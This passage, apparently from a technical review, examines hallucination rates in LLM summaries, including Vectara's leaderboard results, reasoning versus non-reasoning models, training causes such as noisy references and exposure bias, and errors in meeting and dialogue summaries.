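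GPT-4 wrote 43 faulty sentences and the human writers wrote 151. Most of the difference comes from extrinsic errors in two tasks, summarising several articles and summarising code. The human summaries came from the same kinds of website and program as the older datasets, and their writers, much like the BBC journalists, could include what they knew from elsewhere. On intrinsic errors, GPT-4 did clearly better only when summarising several articles, and somewhat better with dialogue. These counts support the claim that GPT-4 kept to the source better than the reference summaries in common use. That claim is narrower than Pu and colleagues' conclusion that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary.

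### Vectara's leaderboard of short articles

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) applies one automatic test to many models. Vectara gave each model 1,000 short documents, most of them from CNN/DailyMail, and asked for a concise summary based only on the passage. Some models refused some documents, so the rates cover the 831 that every model summarised. HHEM, Vectara's hallucination detector, judged each summary as a whole. According to Tamber and colleagues, the median document had about 217 words and a quarter had 42 or fewer.

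By April 2025 four models had rates below 1%: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.7%) and Gemini 2.0 Pro (0.8%), OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting (0.8%) and Vectara's own Mockingbird 2 Echo (0.9%). GPT-4o had a rate of 1.5%.

The error rates of these models are too close to rank them. On 831 documents, 0.7% is about six faulty summaries, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.6%. The rates of the top dozen models, down to GPT-4o, all fall within that interval.

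Such a low rate also means that HHEM raised few false alarms, so its specificity on Gemini 2.0 Flash's summaries must have been about 99% or higher. Missed errors are a bigger concern, because if HHEM caught only half of the faulty summaries, the true rate could be as high as 1.4%.

Changing the detector changed the reported rates of models already on Vectara's leaderboard. The earlier figures below come from eDiscovery Today's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation* (2024) and Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?*, and date from when Vectara used the first version of its detector, HHEM.

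| Model | Earlier board | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3% | 1.7% |
| Intel Neural Chat 7B | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Google Gemini Pro | 4.8% | 7.7% |

GPT-4's rate fell from 3% to 1.8%, moving it from just behind Intel's small model to ahead of it, while Gemini Pro's rate rose by more than half. OpenAI and Google may have updated their models in the meantime, so the detector may not fully explain these changes. Still, GPT-4's lower rate probably doesn't mean that the model improved.

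Vectara has a commercial interest in the leaderboard's results. It sells tools that detect and correct hallucinations, advertises them in its announcements, and has a model of its own near the top. Vectara says it used its commercial HHEM-2.1 detector, but Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at the company, say it used the less accurate open version. The rankings may still be right, but they are better evidence when other judges agree with them.

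### Model size and generation on the same test

The April 2025 table is useful for measuring progress because old and new models summarised the same articles, and the same detector checked their summaries. Alibaba's Qwen models come in many sizes, so we can separate the effect of size from that of model generation. The table shows the percentage of summaries that HHEM flagged.

| Parameters | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
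|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 billion | 25.2 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 to 1.7 billion | 15.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 to 4 billion | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 14 billion | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 32 billion | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 72 billion | 4.3 | – |

In the older generation, larger models made far fewer errors up to about 7 billion parameters, but further increases in size made hardly any difference. In the newer generation, even the smallest model was about as good as the large ones. Meta's Llama models follow the older pattern, with error rates of 20.7% at 1 billion parameters, 7.9% at 3 billion and 5.4% at 8 billion, but still 3.9% at 405 billion.

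The kind of error may also depend on model size. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander et al., 2025), a test of hallucination across many tasks, found that small models made most of the extrinsic errors in summaries. Larger models may be better at keeping to the source even if they still misread some of it. This can't be tested with HHEM's single rate, which doesn't separate extrinsic errors from misreadings.

Most developers' models improved over several generations. The rate for Anthropic's models fell from 17.4% (Claude 2) to 10.1% (Claude 3 Opus) and 4.4% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The rate for Google's small open models fell from 14.8% (Gemma, 7 billion parameters) to 10.1% (Gemma 2, 9 billion) and 2.8% (Gemma 3, 12 billion).

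OpenAI's general models had less room to improve, with rates of 1.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2% for GPT-4.5, but its later reasoning model o3 had a rate of 6.8%. DeepSeek's rate rose from 2.4% for V2.5 to 3.9% for V3 and 8.0% for V3's March 2025 update.

Part of the improvement could be specific to this test, because Vectara published the articles and the models' summaries, and developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not. The fall from 17% to 4% is too large to dismiss for that reason alone, but such training could easily affect how the leading models rank.

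### The longer test of late 2025

Vectara replaced the test in late 2025 because the top models' scores had bunched together. The new test uses a private set of more than 7,700 articles, each up to 32,000 tokens long, from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. Under its stricter instructions, the model must not infer anything or use its own knowledge, and the summary can be at most 20% of the article's length.

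Rates on the new set were much higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest at 3.3%, while the newer and more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These rates describe late 2025, and developers have since released newer models. With this many articles, the margin of error on the lowest rate is only about 0.4 percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the differences between these models in what the detector flagged.

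Vectara classes about half of the articles as high-complexity. Its example is a chip manual page about the pins that set a device's boot order, while its low-complexity example is a personal account of panic attacks. Error rates were consistently higher on the high-complexity articles. They also tended to rise with length when Vectara sorted the articles into ten groups from shortest to longest.

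Longer articles usually get longer summaries, with more facts that could be wrong, so the rise in error rate with article length does not prove that models lose track of long texts. GPT-4o's summaries on the old test averaged 78 words, with an error rate of 1.5%. A 2,000-word article may have a summary of up to 400 words. If the chance of an error per word stayed the same and errors were independent, the error rate for 400-word summaries would be about 7.5%.

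The detector, HHEM, is another source of doubt. Its accuracy on interviews and council meetings changed with length, and may also differ between news stories and chip manuals. The announcement reports no human check of HHEM's results on the new articles.

Refusals can also affect the rankings, because Vectara leaves them out of the error rate. A model that declined the hardest articles would look more faithful than one that tried them all. Vectara limits this effect by restricting its top 25 list to models that answered at least 95% of the time. But refusing even a few per cent of articles could noticeably lower an error rate near 3% if the model would have got those articles wrong.

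### Why reasoning models score worse

Several of the models with high rates are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* compares four of them with non-reasoning models from the same developers. The last row adds Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without reasoning. All rates are for the old set of short articles.

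| Pair (non-reasoning model first) | Non-reasoning rate | Reasoning rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0% | 16.1% | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with thinking | 4.4% | 4.5% | 0.1 |

The reasoning model has the higher rate in every pair, but only two of the gaps are large. The Claude pair, the only one that compares the same model with and without reasoning, shows almost no difference. Two other reasoning models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the five best on the leaderboard, so whatever raised R1's rate is not common to all reasoning models.

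Longer summaries may account for part of QwQ's error rate. QwQ wrote about 202 words per summary, three times as many as Qwen2.5-32B. At Qwen2.5-32B's rate of error per word, summaries of that length would have an error rate of about 9%, so length could explain a little under half of the increase. Length does not explain R1's rate, since its summaries averaged 77 words and V3's averaged 88. It also does not explain why o3 had a rate of 6.8% and GPT-4o 1.5%, since both averaged 78 words.

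To test whether R1's reasoning caused its errors, Vectara took the reasoning R1 had written about each article and added it to V3's prompt. If the reasoning contained the errors, V3 should have picked up some of them. Instead, V3's error rate went from 3.9% to 3.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. When Vectara told V3 to think step by step, its rate fell to 1.5%, which is unlikely to be chance. Reasoning before writing therefore didn't harm V3 and may have helped it. The experiment doesn't show whether the training that taught R1 to reason also changed how it writes summaries.

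R1 often added background knowledge that was not in the source text. Its summary of a short passage about the programme *Weekly Idol* called the programme South Korean, which is true but not in the passage. Another summary described "plants" found in a warehouse as cannabis.

Vectara then asked five people to review the summaries of 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged only one of the two models' summaries. A benign error here is an addition that general knowledge supports.

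| Model | Faulty summaries out of 50 | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

Benign additions account for almost all of the difference between the models. The sample is not representative, because HHEM's disagreements determined which articles it included, so the true share of benign errors in R1's summaries may be lower. Still, the result fits the examples and makes additions the best-supported explanation for R1.

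In the same sample, HHEM was also too lenient with V3. It flagged exactly one summary in each pair, and its labels differed from the annotators' on only six of R1's summaries. It must therefore have flagged at least 40 of R1's summaries and at most 10 of V3's, although the annotators found errors in 19 of the latter. The fourfold gap on the leaderboard may therefore partly reflect errors that HHEM missed in V3's summaries.

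Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* gives hallucination rates from the detector HHEM and from pairs of general language models acting as judges. The table shows these rates in per cent.

| Judge | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
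| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

When the language models were the judges, R1's rate was only about one and a half times V3's, and o1's was lower than GPT-4o's. The differences between o1 and GPT-4o are about five summaries in a thousand, so neither ranking of the two is reliable.

The judges' treatment of additions probably explains much of R1's fall. In the 50-article sample, a general judge with a simple prompt agreed with the human verdict on only 14% of R1's summaries, compared with 88% for HHEM, because it didn't flag most of the benign additions. Prompting the judge to check each sentence raised agreement to 78%. HHEM's scoring of R1 is therefore fair if a summary should contain only what the source supports. A reader who doesn't mind true additions would find R1 much closer to V3.

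FaithJudge gives a very different ranking. Its judge model is shown annotated errors in other summaries of the same article. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists error rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.8% for a later version of R1, both reasoning models, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method also covers question answering and text written from structured data, so these rates may not be for summaries alone.

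FaithJudge is also more lenient towards benign additions. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, it flagged 34 of 84 summaries whose worst error was benign, about half its rate for clear errors. This leniency may favour models that add true background, although it can hardly explain the whole reversal.

Other tests are inconclusive. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* ranks GPT-5's reasoning mode first among 37 models working in Chinese, but it tests accuracy about the world as well as faithfulness to the given context. A 28-model study of conversations found no gain in faithfulness from reasoning ability.

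Nobody has published a breakdown like the one for R1 for the newer reasoning models on the late-2025 test. Ding and colleagues' findings suggest that additions contribute to the errors there too, since more of GPT-5's sentences depended on outside knowledge than were clearly unfaithful. If HHEM flags many sentences that depend on outside knowledge, GPT-5's rate above 10% would be unsurprising. The test's prompt forbids both inference and outside knowledge, so these additions would also break the instructions. But a model could just as well be misreading the long technical articles, and only human labels could distinguish misreadings from additions.

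### How much of the fall comes from better models

A pretrained model had errors in 73% of its XSum summaries in 2020, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had errors in 0.7% of its summaries in 2025. Most of that percentage-point difference comes from the change of test. Three-quarters of XSum's reference summaries contain unsupported details, and models trained on them learned to add such details too. On CNN/DailyMail, pretrained models of the same period already had error rates of about 25%.

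CNN/DailyMail also supplied most of Vectara's short articles, so it allows a closer comparison. Human annotators found errors in 23% of BERTSum's summaries, and HHEM found them in 1.5% of GPT-4o's. HHEM may have missed many faulty summaries, since its open version caught only a third of them in its worst result on interviews and meetings. If HHEM did as badly here, GPT-4o's true rate could be as high as 4.5%, which is still about a fifth of BERTSum's. Some of the remaining difference comes from Vectara's test, because many of its documents were very short and its prompt told the models to keep to the passage.

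The leaderboard compares models using the same articles, prompt and detector. Flan-T5-large, a small model from Google, had an error rate of 18.3% in the April 2025 table, even though its summaries averaged only 21 words. Most leading models of 2025 had rates below 5% with summaries three or four times as long. Together with the gains within the Qwen, Claude and Gemma families, these results are good evidence that better models have error rates several times lower on short, simple articles.

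Error rates below 1% depend on the articles being easy. For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues selected hard examples from the same leaderboard, and people found clear errors in 53% of the summaries. The ten models that wrote them included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had error rates of 1.5% and 4.6% on the full set. The late-2025 results are consistent with this, since newer and generally stronger models had error rates above 10% on longer and more technical articles.

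## How training and word-by-word generation produce unsupported statements

Models make unsupported statements even when summarising a 200-word news story, so some causes must not depend on long inputs. Around 2020, researchers identified several of these causes in models that were each trained to imitate a single collection of summaries. Today's language models learn from far more varied material, and part of the earlier explanation does not apply to them.

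### Reference summaries that add facts

The older way to train a summariser is to collect texts that already come with something like a summary, such as a headline or an opening sentence. Whoever wrote that headline or sentence was free to include facts that the rest of the text leaves out. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a large collection that pairs news text with headlines, and found that 35% of them contained facts missing from the text. In one pair, the source reports that Microsoft is unveiling its first new operating system in five years. The headline reads "Microsoft Makes Long-Awaited Software Upgrade Available to Businesses Thursday", but the source doesn't mention Thursday.

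Such additions are also common in other datasets. Three-quarters of XSum's reference summaries contain them, and Ji and colleagues describe a similar problem in WikiBio, which pairs the fact box from each Wikipedia biography with the article's first sentence. About 62% of those sentences contain information missing from the box.

### What the training loss measures

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For a collection D of sources x and reference summaries y, the usual maximum-likelihood loss is

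L(θ) = − Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

The first sum runs over all the pairs in D and the second over the words of each reference. The loss is small when the model gives each reference word a high probability, whether or not x supports that word.

The Microsoft headline shows the effect, using invented probabilities below. The last column gives 1 − p, where p is the word's probability. Each training step raises the model's score for the reference word in proportion to 1 − p.

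| Word | Supported by the source? | Probability p | Loss (−ln p) | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Upgrade | Yes | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Thursday | No | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

Training treats "Upgrade" and "Thursday" the same way. It also adjusts the model most in response to the words to which the model gave the lowest probability, and these often include unsupported words.

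The model can't learn from this pair how to tell when a launch took place, because nothing in the source indicates the day. It can learn that headlines of this kind often end with a day. Suppose 30% of them do, spread evenly over five weekdays. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, at 6% for each day. If the model then samples words from these probabilities, it will add a day to 30% of its headlines and get the day wrong in four out of five of those. The journalists knew the facts missing from the source, but the model has to guess them, which helps explain why most of the unsupported statements in XSum summaries by models were false.

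The method of picking words also matters, because always choosing the most probable option would leave the day out in this example. Ji and colleagues cite research on dialogue that found more unsupported content when words were picked more randomly.

A model can't lower its loss by ignoring the bad examples because, as Kang and Hashimoto point out, giving zero probability to a single reference would make the loss infinite. They illustrate the problem by fitting one bell curve to two separate clusters of data, one valid and one invalid. The curve with the lowest loss covers both clusters and peaks between them, where there is hardly any data.

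### When models learn to copy and when they learn to invent

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, followed two pretrained models, BART and PEGASUS, as they learned to summarise. The researchers trained each model separately on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, a collection of media interviews, and examined it at ten stages. At each stage, the model summarised the same 800 sources from the dataset it was being trained on. The researchers measured how much wording the model copied and used an automatic detector to estimate the share of faulty sentences.

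The models copied heavily at first, probably because of their pretraining. On XSum, BART matched the references' level of rewording after 10% of its training, and PEGASUS after about 30%. On the other two collections, the models never reworded as much as the references. Many of those references are nearly copies of the source text, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that the models learned these easy examples at the expense of the others.

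On XSum, errors gradually became more common during training, though the researchers had expected them to become rarer. The amount of rewording had levelled off, so it doesn't explain the increase. This fits the idea that the models were picking up unsupported details from the references. On CNN/DailyMail, errors rose when copying fell, so rewording is the likelier cause there. BART's ROUGE score for single words rose from 41.9 to 44.7 between the 10% mark and the end of training on XSum, so a developer who watched only that score would have kept training while the summaries became less faithful.

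The same pattern appeared in single words. One XSum article describes a suspect package at a politician's offices in Belfast. The reference summary contains the word "package", which the article supports, and the word "Party", which it doesn't. BART learned to predict "package" with high confidence early in training and "Party" only later. Throughout training, it generally gave unsupported words lower probabilities than supported ones.

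Goyal and colleagues then changed the loss halfway through training so that it ignored the least predictable words. The XSum summaries became more faithful without copying more from the articles. Since the articles and references stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that learning those words had caused some of the errors.

Ignoring whole summaries with a high loss did not help. The researchers think this is because a 20-word summary may have only three or four unsupported words, which hardly affect its average loss. This may also explain why two other studies disagree. In Kang and Hashimoto's sample, headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found only a marginal difference between clean and noisy examples in the datasets it examined. Noise in the references may therefore be harmful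 but hard to find.

Imitating the references can't explain every error, though. The XSum models misrepresented their sources more than twice as often as the journalists who wrote the references did. Maynez and colleagues attribute these errors to the models' weak understanding of the document as a whole. Ji and colleagues also cite a study in which models still made errors when the references added almost nothing to their sources.

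### Continuing from a mistake

During training, the model predicts each word of a human-written reference summary from the source and the reference's preceding words. When it writes its own summary, it predicts each word from the source and the words it has already generated, some of which may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch "exposure bias".

In the invented meeting, Joan warned about the fares. Suppose the model begins a sentence with "Ruth warned that". It can't go back and change the name. The transcript contains only one warning, so "fares have risen by a third" is still a likely continuation, and the sentence then attributes Joan's warning to Ruth. The training summaries gave the model few examples of how to finish a sentence accurately after a wrong start.

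Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested the idea by training models to translate German medical texts into English and then trying them on other material, including legal texts, film subtitles and the Koran. Human judges counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The hallucination rate was 1% to 2% on medical texts and 33% to 35% on the other material. One model translated a verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as the medicine-leaflet warning "Do not drive or use machines".

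The researchers then compared the probabilities a model assigned to the correct translation and to an unrelated sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar material, the model assigned clearly higher probabilities to the correct translation only for the first few words. After that, it assigned about the same probability to the next word of either sentence. Once a translation had started wrongly, the source did little to correct it.

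Searching harder for a probable translation increased hallucination. Beam search, a common method, keeps several partial outputs at each step and returns the one with the highest overall probability. When Wang and Sennrich increased the number of partial outputs kept from 1 to 50, the hallucination rate rose from 27–28% to 37–39%.

They also tried a form of training in which the model writes whole translations itself and learns from how closely they match the reference. This reduced hallucinations on unfamiliar texts from 33% to 26% for one model and from 35% to 29% for another. Exposure bias seems to contribute, but most of the hallucinations remained. The new training also changed what the model was learning to maximise, so practice on its own words may not explain the whole reduction.

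### Uncertainty about the next word

A model's probabilities also show how unsure it is. The standard measure is predictive entropy. If the possible next words v have probabilities p(v), then

H = − Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more words. The following examples use natural logarithms and, again, invented probabilities.

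| Text so far | Possible next words | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Karim will book the flights by | Friday 0.93, Monday 0.05, Thursday 0.02 | 0.30 |
| The team will discuss the lease again on | Monday to Friday, 0.20 each | 1.61 |
| Karim will | book 0.50, reserve 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Lisbon hosted the World Exposition in | 1998 0.97, 1992 0.03 | 0.13 |

In the second row, high entropy is a useful warning because Ruth put the lease off until next month without naming a day, so any weekday in the summary would be invented. The last two rows show why the warning is imperfect. Entropy can be fairly high because two words are equally good, and it can be very low for a fact that nobody at the meeting mentioned.

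Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, measured the connection in image captions and in sentences written from tables, but not in summaries. For the tables, they ranked a model's sentences by average entropy and had people check three groups, each with 5% of the sentences.

| Average entropy | Faithful to the table | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
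| Lowest 5% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Middle 5% | 78.9% | 87.3% |
| Highest 5% | 41.3% | 46.0% |

Fluency fell along with faithfulness, so very high entropy seems to mark sentences where the model was failing in general. The captions showed a similar trend. For one model, about 3% of the verbs with the lowest entropy were wrong for the picture, compared with 44% of those with the highest.

For individual words, however, the relationship between uncertainty and hallucination was weak. Xiao and Wang trained five versions of each captioning model and separated two kinds of uncertainty. Disagreement between the versions correlated with hallucination at 0.27 to 0.36. The average entropy within each version, which includes harmless choices such as between "book" and "reserve", correlated at only 0.13 to 0.30.

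They then made one captioning model avoid words on which its versions' predictions differed. The share of invented objects in its captions fell from 5.5% to 3.6%, but the captions also became less complete, mentioning 11% fewer objects.

### What still applies to instruction-tuned models

After pretraining, most current language models learn from instructions paired with good answers, a stage called instruction tuning. Some of these examples may be news summaries, but the model no longer learns to summarise only by imitating one noisy collection. If noisy references were still the main cause of errors, most errors should be additions.

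Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, found the opposite when they examined 100 unsupported statements from the more accurate models in their test, which summarised CNN/DailyMail articles. The models had misrepresented the source in 83 of the statements and added an outside fact in 17. One small model, OLMo 7B, made 11 of the 17 additions. The researchers searched a sample of its training documents for facts it had added to summaries and found no evidence of them, so it didn't seem to be repeating its training data. The test covered only one news collection and models from 2024 and earlier, but its results don't fit an explanation based mainly on noisy references.

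Error rates suggest that XSum's references caused much of the gap between older models' results on XSum and on CNN/DailyMail. For models trained on each collection's own references, Pagnoni and colleagues found an error rate 49 percentage points higher on XSum. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, simply prompted Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small instruction-tuned model, to summarise articles from both collections. GPT-4o judged that 25% of its XSum summaries and 17% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries contained errors. The levels aren't comparable across the two studies, because people judged the older summaries, but the gap was only 8 points in the newer study.

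Models trained on clean summaries still make errors. Huang and colleagues also trained models only on summaries in which GPT-4o had found no mistakes. In one test dialogue, Robert offers to collect some balloons and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. One of these models wrote that Robert would help "by providing the address of the store". It had swapped the speakers' roles, an error that is hard to attribute to noisy references.

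Models also still add information that the source lacks. These additions accounted for most of the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and GPT-5 often adds background. News references are an unlikely cause in these models, but instruction tuning may encourage the same habit. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three instruction datasets and found that few examples required the model to use a text supplied by the user. The maximum-likelihood loss then rewards answers written largely from memory, and the study argues that models learn to give the user's text less weight.

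Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, tested the effect of such training. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model, to answer questions and write summaries from supplied texts, then trained it on general instructions without supplied texts. Its average faithfulness score on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55, even though the prompts included an instruction not to add new information. Its answers also became longer, but faithfulness fell substantially even among those no longer than the reference.

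This is good evidence that instruction tuning can make a model less faithful, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Wu and colleagues measured faithfulness with SummaC, the entailment method described earlier, which may mistake freer wording for error. Faithfulness should also drop less when developers mix source-based tasks into their instruction data.

Exposure bias should still affect any model that learns from finished answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that such training presents every preceding word as correct, so the model never learns to recover from a mistake. Two experiments support this idea, although neither used summaries. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports that when small models learn to reason by imitating a larger one, errors build up quickly once they have to continue their own text. *Beyond Next-Token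 Alignment* (2026) measured how far a small model's predictions differed from those of the larger model it imitated. The total difference grew faster when the small model continued its own text than when it continued the correct text. A constant extra difference at each word would also make the total grow faster, so the result doesn't prove that one error leads to more.

There is less evidence from summaries. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* found that instruction-tuned models were least faithful near the end of long summaries. Its comparison with human-written summaries indicates that putting the main points first, as summaries usually do, can't fully explain the decline. Accumulating errors or a weakening focus on the source could also contribute. The weak dependence between neighbouring sentences in Ding and colleagues' data suggests that errors accumulate only modestly,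 if at all.

Many developers now add a further training stage in which the model writes its own answers and learns from ratings of them. This gives it practice in continuing its own words, but what it learns depends on which answers are rated highly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment, models trained on people's choices between summaries learned mostly to copy. They copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on CNN/DailyMail, and their summaries were accurate 90% of the time on Reddit and 95% on CNN/DailyMail.

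The findings on entropy are the hardest to apply to large language models. Xiao and Wang's models were small and trained for a single task. A large language model has learned far more about the world, so it can assign high probability to a fact that isn't in the source, such as the year of Lisbon's World Exposition. Low entropy may still indicate that such a model has the information to choose the next word, but it can't show whether that information came from the source.

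## Error rates on long transcripts that cover many topics

People in a meeting are still working out what matters, whereas a news writer has already decided this and put the material in order. They interrupt each other, return to earlier topics and reverse decisions they made half an hour before. They also mix facts with opinions and proposals, often without saying which is which. To report one decision correctly, a model may have to combine a proposal, an objection and a reply from three different people.

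Real meetings are much longer than the invented one about the workshop. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 300 meetings for *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, which average eight speakers, 645 sentences and about 10,300 tokens. Published error rates for conversation summaries vary widely. One study reports that up to 75% of the content of some summaries is hallucinated, while Zhou and colleagues find that the transcript supports 98% of the facts in GPT-5's meeting summaries. The two studies gave the models different tasks and counted errors differently.

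### Errors typical of dialogue

Tang and colleagues had professional annotators explain every error they found in summaries of interviews and council meetings, and used the explanations to define error types. Besides additions and plain contradictions, they found the following types.

| Type | What the transcript supports | What the summary claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or thing | The fleet that will replace the current one is over budget. | The current fleet is over budget. |
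| Opinion stated as fact | A travel expert thinks airlines have lost the right to regulate themselves. | Airlines have lost that right. |
| Wrong tense or modality | A ruling could let students graduate without passing. | A judge has allowed it. |
| Faulty reasoning | Three carmakers will cut 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 jobs. | They will cut 300,000 jobs in total. |
| Shift in meaning | A trial will resume on Monday. | It will begin on Monday. |

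*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) also covers errors in how turns relate to each other. In one example, a user asks an AI assistant for fun shows, the assistant suggests one on Netflix, and the user replies that they only have Peacock, a rival service. The summary says that the user asked for shows on Peacock and that the assistant then suggested some on Netflix. Both services come up in the chat, but the changed order makes it look as if the assistant ignored the request.

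Another of their types, "viewpoint distortion", occurs when a summary presents a speaker's claim as established fact. In the invented meeting, "Fares have risen by a third" would be an example, because the transcript shows only that Joan said so. Ramnath and colleagues count this type separately from hallucinations because it does little harm in a summary of a casual chat but could matter in a record of a bank's conversation with a client.

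The study examined summaries that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote of 192 chats. About 70% of the summaries contained at least one hallucination, and 21% contained a viewpoint distortion. Since 62% had a hallucination about the content of a turn, in at least 8% the only hallucinations concerned the order of turns or who said what. A checker that looks at each turn in isolation could easily miss these. The chats had only two participants, labelled "Human" and "Assistant", so attributing statements to the wrong speaker may be more common in summaries of meetings with eight people.

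Language models also have trouble detecting some of these errors. When Ramnath and colleagues gave GPT-5 a definition and examples of each type of error, its balanced accuracy was 71% for wrong speakers but only 55% for changes of meaning, which is little better than guessing.

### Main and marginal topics

People often want to know what a meeting decided about one topic. Tang and colleagues tested single-topic summaries of 50 interviews and 50 council meetings, each 800 to 1,200 words long. A language model proposed three topics for each transcript, and five models from 2023 wrote a short summary of each topic. Annotators judged about three quarters of the topics to be main topics and the rest marginal. The table shows the percentage of summary sentences that contained an error.

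| Model | Interviews: main | Interviews: marginal | Meetings: main | Meetings: marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 17.6 | 36.8 |
| WizardLM-7B | 29.1 | 36.4 | 21.3 | 42.4 |
| WizardLM-13B | 17.4 | 27.2 | 15.8 | 25.4 |
| WizardLM-30B | 14.6 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 26.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.8 | 13.6 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Average | 17.5 | 27.8 | 14.4 | 27.8 |

Every model made more errors on marginal topics. Current models are much better than these, but the comparison is still useful because both kinds of topic came from the same transcripts. All the transcripts were fairly short, so length can't explain the difference. The transcripts contained less information about marginal topics, and most of the models added information from outside the transcript to compensate. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this much less. It tended to write about something else in the transcript instead, and occasionally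 said that the transcript did not discuss the topic.

The models also made more errors on the main topics of interviews than on those of meetings. Tang and colleagues suggest that information about a topic is more spread out in interviews, so a model has to combine more turns.

The figures come from human labels, and agreement between annotators was only 0.42 for interviews and 0.34 for meetings, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers then reviewed the annotators' explanations and removed errors marked by mistake. This review could not recover errors the annotators had missed, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

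An automatic detector would have exaggerated the effect of marginal topics. On interviews, GPT-4 caught 31% of the wrong sentences about main topics and 66% of those about marginal ones, probably because outside information is easier to spot. It also flagged 1.4% of the correct sentences about main topics and 5.7% of those about marginal ones. True error rates of 17.5% for main topics and 27.8% for marginal ones would therefore appear as about 7% and 22%, making the marginal rate seem three times as high instead of about 1.6 times.

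### Topics that the source does not discuss

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models sets of two to ten documents of about 750 words each and asked for bullet-point summaries of one subtopic. The documents were news articles or conversations, such as medical appointments and debates. Other researchers had generated them from lists of facts, so Belem and colleagues knew which facts belonged to each subtopic.

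A bullet point counted as hallucinated if it matched none of the listed facts on the subtopic. By this measure, average hallucination rates were 20% to 45% for news and 52% to 75% for conversations.

These rates include many statements that the source supports, because a bullet point also counts as hallucinated if it accurately reports a fact about another subtopic or is too general to match anything on the list. Belem and colleagues checked more than 700 bullet points by hand, using sets of two documents. When they asked GPT-4o to summarise a single subtopic in news, they found 55 errors. None was a fabrication, and about 22% misrepresented the source. Most of the others were too general, repetitive or off the subtopic.

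Across the five models, misrepresentations and fabrications together made up about 19% to 40% of the errors in this test. If those shares also applied to the 45% rate for news, about 9% to 18% of the news bullet points would be factually inconsistent. The shares may differ for conversations, so it is unclear how much of the 75% rate reflects unsupported content.

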